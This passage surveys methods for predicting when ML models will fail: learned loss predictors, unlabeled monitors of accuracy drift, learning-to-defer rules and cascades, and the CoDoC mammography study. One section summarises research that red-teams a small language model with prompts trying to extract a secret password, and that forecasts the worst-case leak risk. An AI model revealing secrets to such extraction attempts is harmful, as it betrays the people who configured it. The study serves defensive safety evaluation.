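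The final test used photographs of house numbers. DEUP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the base model's loss on these photographs, compared with 0.381 for an ensemble and 0.287 for Monte Carlo dropout. The method that supplied DEUP's variance input scored 0.378 by itself, so the learned combination added about 0.05. Because every output on a house number is wrong, the correlation shows how well each method ranks errors by the base model's confidence, not how well it separates right outputs from wrong ones. DEUP and the ensemble tied at distinguishing house numbers from familiar photographs, with an AUROC of 0.933.

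A learned loss predictor can detect errors that an ensemble's variance misses. If every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, the variance is low, but held-out losses can still show that errors are common on such inputs. *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022) applied this idea by training a second model to predict how far off a translation-quality model's ratings would be.

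DEUP assumes that density and variance will relate to loss on future data as they did on the left-out classes. If that relation changes, DEUP can predict too much or too little loss. The base model may still answer correctly when inputs have an unfamiliar style, as with some of the lynx cartoons that ViLU scored as uncertain. And when the correct answer changes but the input doesn't, as after an election, neither density nor variance reflects the new errors.

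### Making the base model's failures easier to forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) retrain the base model instead. They forecast how close a model will come to failure on the worst input in a large set, using its results on a much smaller set. In their main language-model experiment, the system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B a password it must not reveal, and each user prompt tries to extract the password. The risk of a prompt is p, the probability that the reply begins with the password. They use 44 prompts to estimate the highest p among 891 others.

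The forecasting method, which Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends a straight line. It converts each p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest of the 44 scores and plots them against their estimated rarity. The highest score gets a frequency of 1/45, the next 2/45, and so on. A line through these ten points, extended to a frequency of 1/892, gives the forecast for the worst of the 891 prompts.

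Suppose the line passes through a score of −2, or a p of about 0.06%, at a frequency of 1/45, and the score rises by 0.5 whenever the frequency falls by a factor of e (about 2.7). Extending the line to a frequency of 1/892 raises the score by about 1.5, so the forecast is a score of about −0.5, or a p of 19%. This forecast will be far too low if the large set contains a rare and more dangerous kind of prompt that the small one lacks.

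Schwarzer and Niekum use the gap between the line and the actual highest scores as a training loss for the language model. They repeatedly split the prompts for 33 training passwords into small and large sets and adjust the model to narrow the gap. They then test it on seven other passwords. A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so the method uses only the parts of the gradient that would lower a prompt's risk. In an earlier version of the experiment without this rule, the highest probability of a leak on the test passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

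In the distribution shift test, all 44 prompts in the small set came from the mildest of five prompt families, and the 891 in the large set came from the other four. The table gives the forecast's mean squared error in log10 p.

| Model and forecast | Families mixed at random | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.08 | 13.83 |
| Original model, forecast corrected afterwards | 0.739 | 1.184 |
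| Retrained model | 0.070 | 0.455 |

Taking square roots of the figures gives the typical error. With different families, the forecast was off by a factor of about 5,200 for the original model and about 4.7 for the retrained model. With mixed families, the factors were about 57 and 1.8. Retraining greatly reduced the error in both settings, but it didn't reduce the proportional effect of the shift, which multiplied the squared error by 4.5 for the original model and by 6.5 for the retrained one.

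Training also accounted for this shift, because the training sets were split by family in the same way. Using that information alone, a simple correction to the forecast, fitted on the training passwords, removed 91% of the squared error under the shift without changing the model (second row of the table).

The retrained model was more predictable and also much safer. Its worst probability of a leak under the shift fell by an average of 21 powers of ten, so training a model directly to lower its risk might achieve much of the same result. In a second version of the test, with a stricter system prompt, the squared error was 1.157 after direct training and 0.835 after training on the forecast.

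A forecast of this kind could help a company decide whether to release a model. But even an accurate one can't replace an error predictor, because it doesn't identify the prompt that will cause the failure, so the company couldn't use it to decide which of the model's outputs to withhold.

### Detecting a fall in accuracy without labels

None of these preparations covers every shift, so a hospital also needs a way to notice when its model starts to do worse. Labels for new cases may arrive late or not at all. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement between versions of the model instead of labels.

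The base model's last layer outputs a probability distribution over the raw class scores, and sampling from it produces alternative answers for each input. For a batch of inputs, the monitor samples several sets of answers, finds the share of the batch on which each set differs from the base model's own answers, and keeps the highest share.

Before the model goes into use, the engineer repeats this on many batches of familiar data and sets an alarm level that only, say, 5% of them exceed, so about one batch in 20 will cause a false alarm when the data hasn't changed. If the level is 9%, a new batch that reaches 14% sets off the alarm. The monitor doesn't need the original training data, which privacy rules might prevent a hospital from keeping on the machine.

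Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data that included tissue slides and hospital records, and report few false alarms when a shift didn't lower accuracy. They also prove, under assumptions about the shift, that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones. If the model becomes confidently wrong on a new disease, its alternative answers may all repeat the same mistake, so disagreement among them won't rise.

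The monitor produces one result for the whole batch. If disagreement is 14% in a batch of 200 scans, one set of alternative answers differs from the base model's on 28 scans, but the base model may be right on many of those and wrong on others where the answers agree. The hospital therefore still needs an error predictor to choose which diagnoses to withhold.

An alarm is only a reason to label a sample and check the error predictor, which may still rank the outputs well. In the earlier example, the base model's error rate rose from 5% to 40% but the ranking was unaffected. A sample of 300 accepted diagnoses would then contain about 39 errors instead of 4, enough to show that the cut-off has to change. Checking the ranking also requires labels for some of the withheld diagnoses.

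Those labels may be more useful for retraining the base model than for training the predictor. When Kamath and colleagues allowed training on questions from the test domain itself, retraining the question-answering model and using its softmax confidence gave a lower AURC (0.164) than an error predictor trained on the same kind of data (0.179). But retraining the base model changes which errors it makes, so the hospital would then have to refit its error predictor.

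## Deferring to people: predicting the model's errors and the expert's

Passing a doubtful diagnosis from a model to a doctor helps only if the doctor is more likely to get it right. A hospital that uses only an error predictor for the model in effect assumes that its doctors are equally reliable on every scan. *Learning to defer* avoids this assumption by predicting the expert's mistakes as well as the model's.

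### The deferral rule

Let m(x) be the chance that the base model's output on input x is right, and e(x) the chance that the expert's answer is right. A wrong answer costs 1, and asking the expert costs c. Keeping the model's output then has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), and deferring has an expected cost of 1 − e(x) + c. Deferring is cheaper when

e(x) − c > m(x)

Making this comparison for every input minimizes the total cost, as long as the choice on one input doesn't affect the others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved this for c = 0, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to include c. Chow's rule is the special case in which e(x) is the same for every input.

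Suppose a hospital sees two equally common kinds of scan, asking a doctor is free, and the model's confidence equals its chance of being right.

| Kind of scan | Model right | Doctor right | Right under the optimal rule | Right if the hospital defers below 0.6 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 80% | 80% (doctor) | 70% (model) |
| Second | 55% | 50% | 55% (model) | 50% (doctor) |
| Average | 62.5% | 65% | 67.5% | 60% |

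The confidence cut-off does worse than never deferring and worse than always deferring. No other cut-off reaches 67.5% either, because any cut-off high enough to defer the first kind of scan also defers the second. If asking the doctor has a cost c, the hospital should still defer the first kind of scan as long as c is below 0.10, the doctor's advantage on those scans. If the doctors have time for only a tenth of all scans, they should get the tenth with the largest e(x) − m(x).

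*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example of the second kind. A model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The doctor may also have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history.

When asking is free, deferring changes the result only where exactly one of the two is right. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) uses this to reduce the problem, for a single expert and a fixed model, to ordinary classification on those cases. The classifier learns which of the two is right, but it doesn't learn how much there is to gain. Suppose that on one kind of scan only the doctor is right 2% of the time and only the model is right 0% of the time, while on another kind the figures are 30% and 10%. The classifier is surer about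 the first kind (100% against 75%), but deferring the second kind gains ten times as much accuracy, 20 points against 2. A hospital with few doctors would therefore need the difference e(x) − m(x) itself. (The example is this text's own.)

### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

Madras and colleagues trained a classifier and a deferral rule at the same time. Each training example consists of an input, the correct label and the expert's answer. The network has two outputs, a prediction and a probability π of deferring, and its loss on one example is

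(1 − π) × (model's loss) + π × (expert's loss)

Training raises π, the probability of deferring, on cases where the expert's loss is lower than the model's. The model's own loss has little weight when π is high, so training fits the classifier mainly to the cases it will keep. During training, the method randomly chooses whether to defer, with probability π, and uses a smooth approximation of that choice so that gradients can pass through it. In use, the system defers when π is above 0.5. The decision-makers in the experiments were partly simulated because real decision data are hard to obtain.

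When Mozannar and Sontag extended this loss to several classes and used it to train a model on CIFAR-10, the model learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the classifier looked better than the expert on every training image. Error predictors trained on memorised images have much the same problem.

### Adding a "defer" class

The quantity that a hospital wants to minimise is the number of wrong final answers, which changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth surrogate. Their network has K class scores plus one more for a "defer" class, and a softmax turns all K + 1 scores into probabilities p₁ to p_K and p_defer. If y is the correct class, the loss is

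−log p_y − [expert is right] × log p_defer

where the bracket is 1 if the expert's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term raises the probability of the correct class. The second raises the probability of deferring, but only on examples that the expert gets right. The system defers when "defer" has the highest score of all.

To see why this works, take a large group of inputs that look the same to the network. Let q_k be the share whose correct class is k, and e the share that the expert gets right. The average loss is −(q₁ log p₁ + … + q_K log p_K) − e log p_defer. The weights in this sum add up to 1 + e, and the loss is lowest when each probability is proportional to its weight:

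p_k = q_k/(1 + e) and p_defer = e/(1 + e)

"Defer" therefore has the highest score when e exceeds the largest q_k, which is the optimal rule with c = 0. For the first kind of scan in the table, the leading class scores 0.70/1.80, or 0.39, and "defer" scores 0.80/1.80, or 0.44, so the system defers. For the second kind, the scores are 0.37 and 0.33, so the system does not defer.

This property is called *consistency*. It guarantees that whatever minimises the surrogate also makes the optimal decisions, given unlimited data and a network able to represent any function. The guarantee does not cover small networks or small training sets. Realizable consistency is a different guarantee, which applies to a restricted class of models. If some classifier and deferral rule in that class make no errors together, minimising the surrogate finds a pair that does nearly as well. Mozannar and Sontag proved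 that their version of Madras and colleagues' loss has this second property but not the first. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) looks for losses that have both.

### Estimating how often the expert is right

Rearranging the formula for p_defer gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, e = p_defer/(1 − p_defer). Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this estimate is often above 100%, because a trained network can produce a p_defer above 1/2, although the ideal solution never does. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, this happened for 39.4% of the test images.

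Their alternative trains K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. K of them ask whether the input belongs to a given class, and the last asks whether the expert is right. With φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), the loss is

φ(g_y) + Σ φ(−g_k) + φ(g_defer) if the expert is right, or φ(−g_defer) if the expert is wrong

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The estimate of e(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−g_defer)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The last term is the cross-entropy loss on the expert's own failure label, so the method amounts to a classifier with an error predictor for the expert attached to the same network. It is also consistent.

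On CIFAR-10, the estimated accuracy of the expert differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the "defer" class when estimates above 100% were capped at 100%. Verma and Nalisnick report that the whole system classified at least as accurately.

Deciding which outputs to withhold only requires ranking them by how likely they are to be wrong. But a deferral rule compares the model's estimated chance of being right with the expert's, so the two estimates have to be on the same scale. If the model's confidence is 85% on scans where it is right 70% of the time, the hospital won't send those scans to a doctor who is right 80% of the time.

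### Fitting the deferral rule afterwards

Both losses assume that asking the expert is free. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that they work badly when it has a fixed cost c. In a general form of the "defer"-class loss, the cost adds a term that rewards the network for giving some probability to every class. On inputs where the expert is always wrong, the ideal output for class k becomes

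p_k = (q_k + c)/(1 + Kc)

With 100 classes and c = 0.1, a class that is certainly correct should get a probability of only 1.1/11, or 0.10, and every other class 0.009. The correct class still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent, but the margin is so small that a network trained on limited data easily confuses the classes. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula omits the extra term only on examples the expert gets right.

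Narasimhan and colleagues propose two repairs. The first trains one network with c = 0 to estimate both m(x) and e(x), and brings the cost in only at the moment of decision, by checking whether e(x) − c exceeds m(x). The hospital can then change c without any retraining. The second repair freezes the classifier and trains a separate score r(x) with the loss

[model is wrong] × φ(r) + (c + [expert is wrong]) × φ(−r)

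If the model's error rate on a type of scan is 30% and the expert's is 20%, the best r(x) corresponds to a deferral probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20 + c). This is 0.55 when c = 0.05, so the system defers, and 0.46 when c = 0.15, so the system keeps the case.

On three image datasets, both repairs beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few cases. The first did slightly better on these images but worse on an artificial problem where the classifier was too simple to estimate m(x) well. This is the main weakness of fitting afterwards, since errors in the classifier's probabilities carry over to the deferral rule. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) derive another rule of this kind in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They reweight the data once towards cases where the model does well and once towards cases where the expert does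 well. The rule then defers according to the ratio of the two distributions.

### Joint or separate training

In theory, a sufficiently flexible classifier gains nothing from joint training, because the best classifier for the combined system is the same as the best classifier on its own. Joint training can help when the classifier is too small, or has too little data, to predict well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases that a linear classifier can't fit at once. If the expert handles one group perfectly, the classifier should ignore that group and fit the other.

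They tested the idea on artificial data of this sort. The jointly trained system was 6.4 points more accurate on average than one with separately trained linear models for the task and the expert, but only after they switched off the classifier's loss on examples the expert got right. With the original loss, the one their consistency theorem covers, joint training only matched the separate models.

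The original loss did help on CIFAR-10 when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Part of the gain probably comes from sharing one network between the two tasks, since the separate method trained two networks on the same few images. Narasimhan and colleagues' first repair also shares a network, so it may keep some of this benefit.

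For a hospital, the practical arguments mostly favour fitting the deferral rule after training the classifier. A purchased diagnostic model often can't be retrained. A classifier that has learned to leave certain scans to a particular doctor will also do poorly on those scans when that doctor is away, whereas a separate deferral rule leaves the classifier unchanged.

### Handing over to a second model

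The expert can also be a larger model that takes more computation to run, an arrangement called a *cascade*. The same rule applies, with c representing the extra computation. Running the larger model just to measure its confidence would use the computation that the cascade is meant to save, so many cascades use only the first model's confidence.

Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this is as good as the optimal rule when ranking inputs by m(x) gives the same order as ranking them by m(x) − e(x). One such case is a second model that is equally accurate on every input. They also identified cases where the first model's confidence fails:

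- The second model may be a specialist. In one test it had trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet but on only 2% or 4% of the others. Confidence-based deferral sent it difficult pictures of other things, which it got wrong.
- Some labels may be random. Both models are then at chance on those inputs, so the extra computation is wasted, but the first model's low confidence triggers a deferral anyway.
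- The data may change. Here both models trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 500 images and the rest had 50, and the test set contained all classes equally often.

As a remedy, they trained a small network on held-out examples, with the first model's class probabilities as its only input. The target is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right and 0 otherwise. Trained with squared error, the network converges to the average of that target, which is e(x) − m(x). Its gains over confidence-based deferral became clearer as class imbalance grew, because the second, larger model did better on the rare classes and the network learned to defer those examples to it.

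This is direct evidence that a learned deferral rule can help under distribution shift, but the shift affects only how common each class is. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave unfamiliar inputs to future work. The small network could also overfit badly, even with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other photographs, its errors were harder to predict, and the network did well on its training data but poorly on new images. When both models were generalists and the data didn't change, confidence alone worked about as well as any other method.

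Language models tend to fail on the same questions, which limits what a cascade can gain. Suppose two models are each 60% accurate and, like the pairs that Ashuach and colleagues tested on factual questions, are right or wrong together about 80% of the time. Both are then right on 50% of questions and both wrong on 30%, and each is the only one right on 10%. A perfect error predictor for the first model would hand over 40% of the questions, and the second model would get only a quarter of those right. A perfect deferral rule would reach the same 70% accuracy by handing over just 10%. A much stronger second model would change these numbers, but the rule would still need to predict where the two models differ. Deferral research has begun to cover language models too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a framework for allocating questions when language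 models extract answers from a text.

### CoDoC in breast-cancer screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) applied deferral to medical images. Its system, CoDoC, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and uses only its score for each image, since regulation or ownership often prevents changes to the model.

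CoDoC learns from records that contain the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how the scores are distributed in four groups: women with and without cancer whom the clinicians recalled for further tests, and women with and without cancer whom they cleared. It then works out, for every score, what deferral would gain or lose. Suppose the model recalls women with scores around 0.6. Among healthy women, 1% have such a score and would be cleared by the clinicians. Among women with cancer, 0.5% have such a score and would be missed by them. Deferring at that score raises specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) by 1 point and lowers sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 0.5 points. Whether that is worth doing depends on the weights the hospital gives the two. (These numbers are invented.)

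Cancers are rare in screening, and the British data used to fit the rule contained only 243 among 12,169 cases. Many cut-offs would fit so few cancers equally well, so CoDoC smooths the four distributions before comparing them. The amount of smoothing was chosen using a larger validation set.

The test set covered 25,856 women screened at two English centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. The table gives percentages.

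| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |

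The last row is the best evidence for deferral. Compared with ordinary double reading, CoDoC would have found about three more cancers and recalled about 200 fewer healthy women, with 1.4 fewer human readings per woman. The abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

The setting for sensitivity is less clearly an improvement, because it would have found about 14 more cancers but recalled about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity "non-inferior" because their test allows a drop of up to five percentage points, which is a large margin when double reading recalls only 3.9% of healthy women.

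Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC's deferral rule to old records of real mammograms, readers' opinions and biopsies. No reader ever received a case because CoDoC had deferred it, and Google DeepMind (2023) itself calls the medical setting "hypothetical".

The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, with five commercial diagnostic models. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. The researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the model's score could have significantly improved results for the other two. A rule that also used the image might have done better, since a single score can't distinguish scans that are hard for the model from scans that are hard for everyone.

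### Few expert answers

Training a model to predict an expert's errors requires cases that the expert has answered and whose correct answer is known. Hospitals have many labelled scans, but far fewer with an independent opinion from the doctor who will take the deferred cases. Good doctors also make few errors for the model to learn from. For two-class problems, Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the error of a jointly trained system includes a term that shrinks as the number of expert errors in the training data grows, rather than as the total number of examples grows.

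One experiment tested whether a small set of expert labels could be extended to more images. It used CIFAR10H, which records how about fifty people labelled each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Drawing one of those labels at random for each image gave a simulated expert who was right 95.2% of the time. Half of the images, containing roughly 240 expert errors, were used for training. A network learned from these images to predict whether the expert would be wrong, then filled in the missing expert labels for the 50,000 ordinary training images. Joint training on the completed data gave a system accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separately trained models of the classifier and the expert.

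The separate models thus did no better than asking the expert about every image. With the filled-in labels, the system scored about one point higher than the expert alone, and it still deferred 48% of the images. For the expert's answers, the loss depends only on whether they are right, so the first network had a simpler task than predicting the answers themselves.

Once deferral begins, doctors see only the scans that the system sends them, so the hospital learns nothing new about how they would do on the rest. If a doctor gets better at reading a kind of scan that the model keeps, the hospital will have no record of it. Sending the doctors a small random sample of all scans would fix this, though it would take some of their time.

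### Experts who differ and change

Most of these methods forecast the errors of a single expert, who may be an average of many. Suppose two doctors take turns reading a certain kind of scan, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their average is 75%, so a system whose model is right 70% of the time would always defer. A rule that took account of who was on duty would defer only to the first doctor and use the model in place of the second, which would raise accuracy to 80%. Madras and colleagues hope that a model trained on some decision-makers will generalise to others, because people tend to share the same weaknesses. Doctors may all struggle with an especially difficult type of scan, but shared weaknesses can't help a model predict differences like the one between these two. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the case where experts vary, and the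 2026 work on expert-conditional advice cites a 2025 method for missing expert labels.

Overall accuracy can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert on offensive language who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. Their classifier's false positive rate was 0.226 higher on the tweets in African-American English. A system that combined the classifier and the expert using separate confidence models nearly doubled this gap, to 0.449, even though the expert's own gap was only 0.03.

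A harder problem is that deferral may change the expert's accuracy. The readers in the British records saw every woman, about 1.6% of whom had cancer. Under CoDoC they would see a selected group, with few easy cases and perhaps a much higher share of cancers. A reader who gets used to finding cancer more often may start to recall more women, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Having fewer scans to read could improve concentration, but reading only ambiguous ones all day could reduce it. Researchers can't measure these effects from old records or with a simulated expert whose accuracy they fixed beforehand. The optimal rule assumes that deferring one case leaves the expert's accuracy on the others unchanged, and only a trial in which doctors receive the deferred cases can test that.

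Seeing the model's answer can also change a doctor's diagnosis. Verma and Nalisnick cite work by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI systems misled physicians into wrong diagnoses, even when the physicians were initially confident. If the hospital displays the model's doubtful answer next to a deferred scan, the doctor's accuracy may differ from that in the records.

### When both forecasts drift

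Distribution shift can make the forecasts of both the model's and the expert's errors less accurate, but the deferral decision depends only on the difference between the two forecasts. In the earlier example, the model is right on 70% of the first kind of scan and 55% of the second, and the doctor is right on 80% and 50%. If a new scanner lowers all four figures by ten points, the best rule is still to defer the first kind to the doctor and leave the second to the model, although accuracy falls from 67.5% to 57.5%.

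If the new scanner confuses only the model, its accuracy drops to 60% and 45% while the doctor's stays at 80% and 50%. The hospital should now defer both kinds of scan and would be right 65% of the time. The old rule keeps the second kind and gets 62.5%. A shift that hurts the doctor more than the model causes the opposite mistake, too many deferrals. An alarm on the model's accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so the hospital would have to check both on the same newly labelled scans. (The figures are this text's own.)

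Dvijotham and colleagues describe CoDoC as robust to various forms of distribution shift. In one test, they used American mammograms and a diagnostic model from other developers, and CoDoC matched the readers' sensitivity of 96.7% while raising specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. But they had refitted CoDoC on 7,074 examinations from the same American dataset, so the result shows only that the method can work in another hospital after refitting. Testing the original rule on the American data would have shown whether its forecasts stay accurate without refitting. The sensitivity was also measured on only about 30 cancers, so a single missed case would change it by more than three points.
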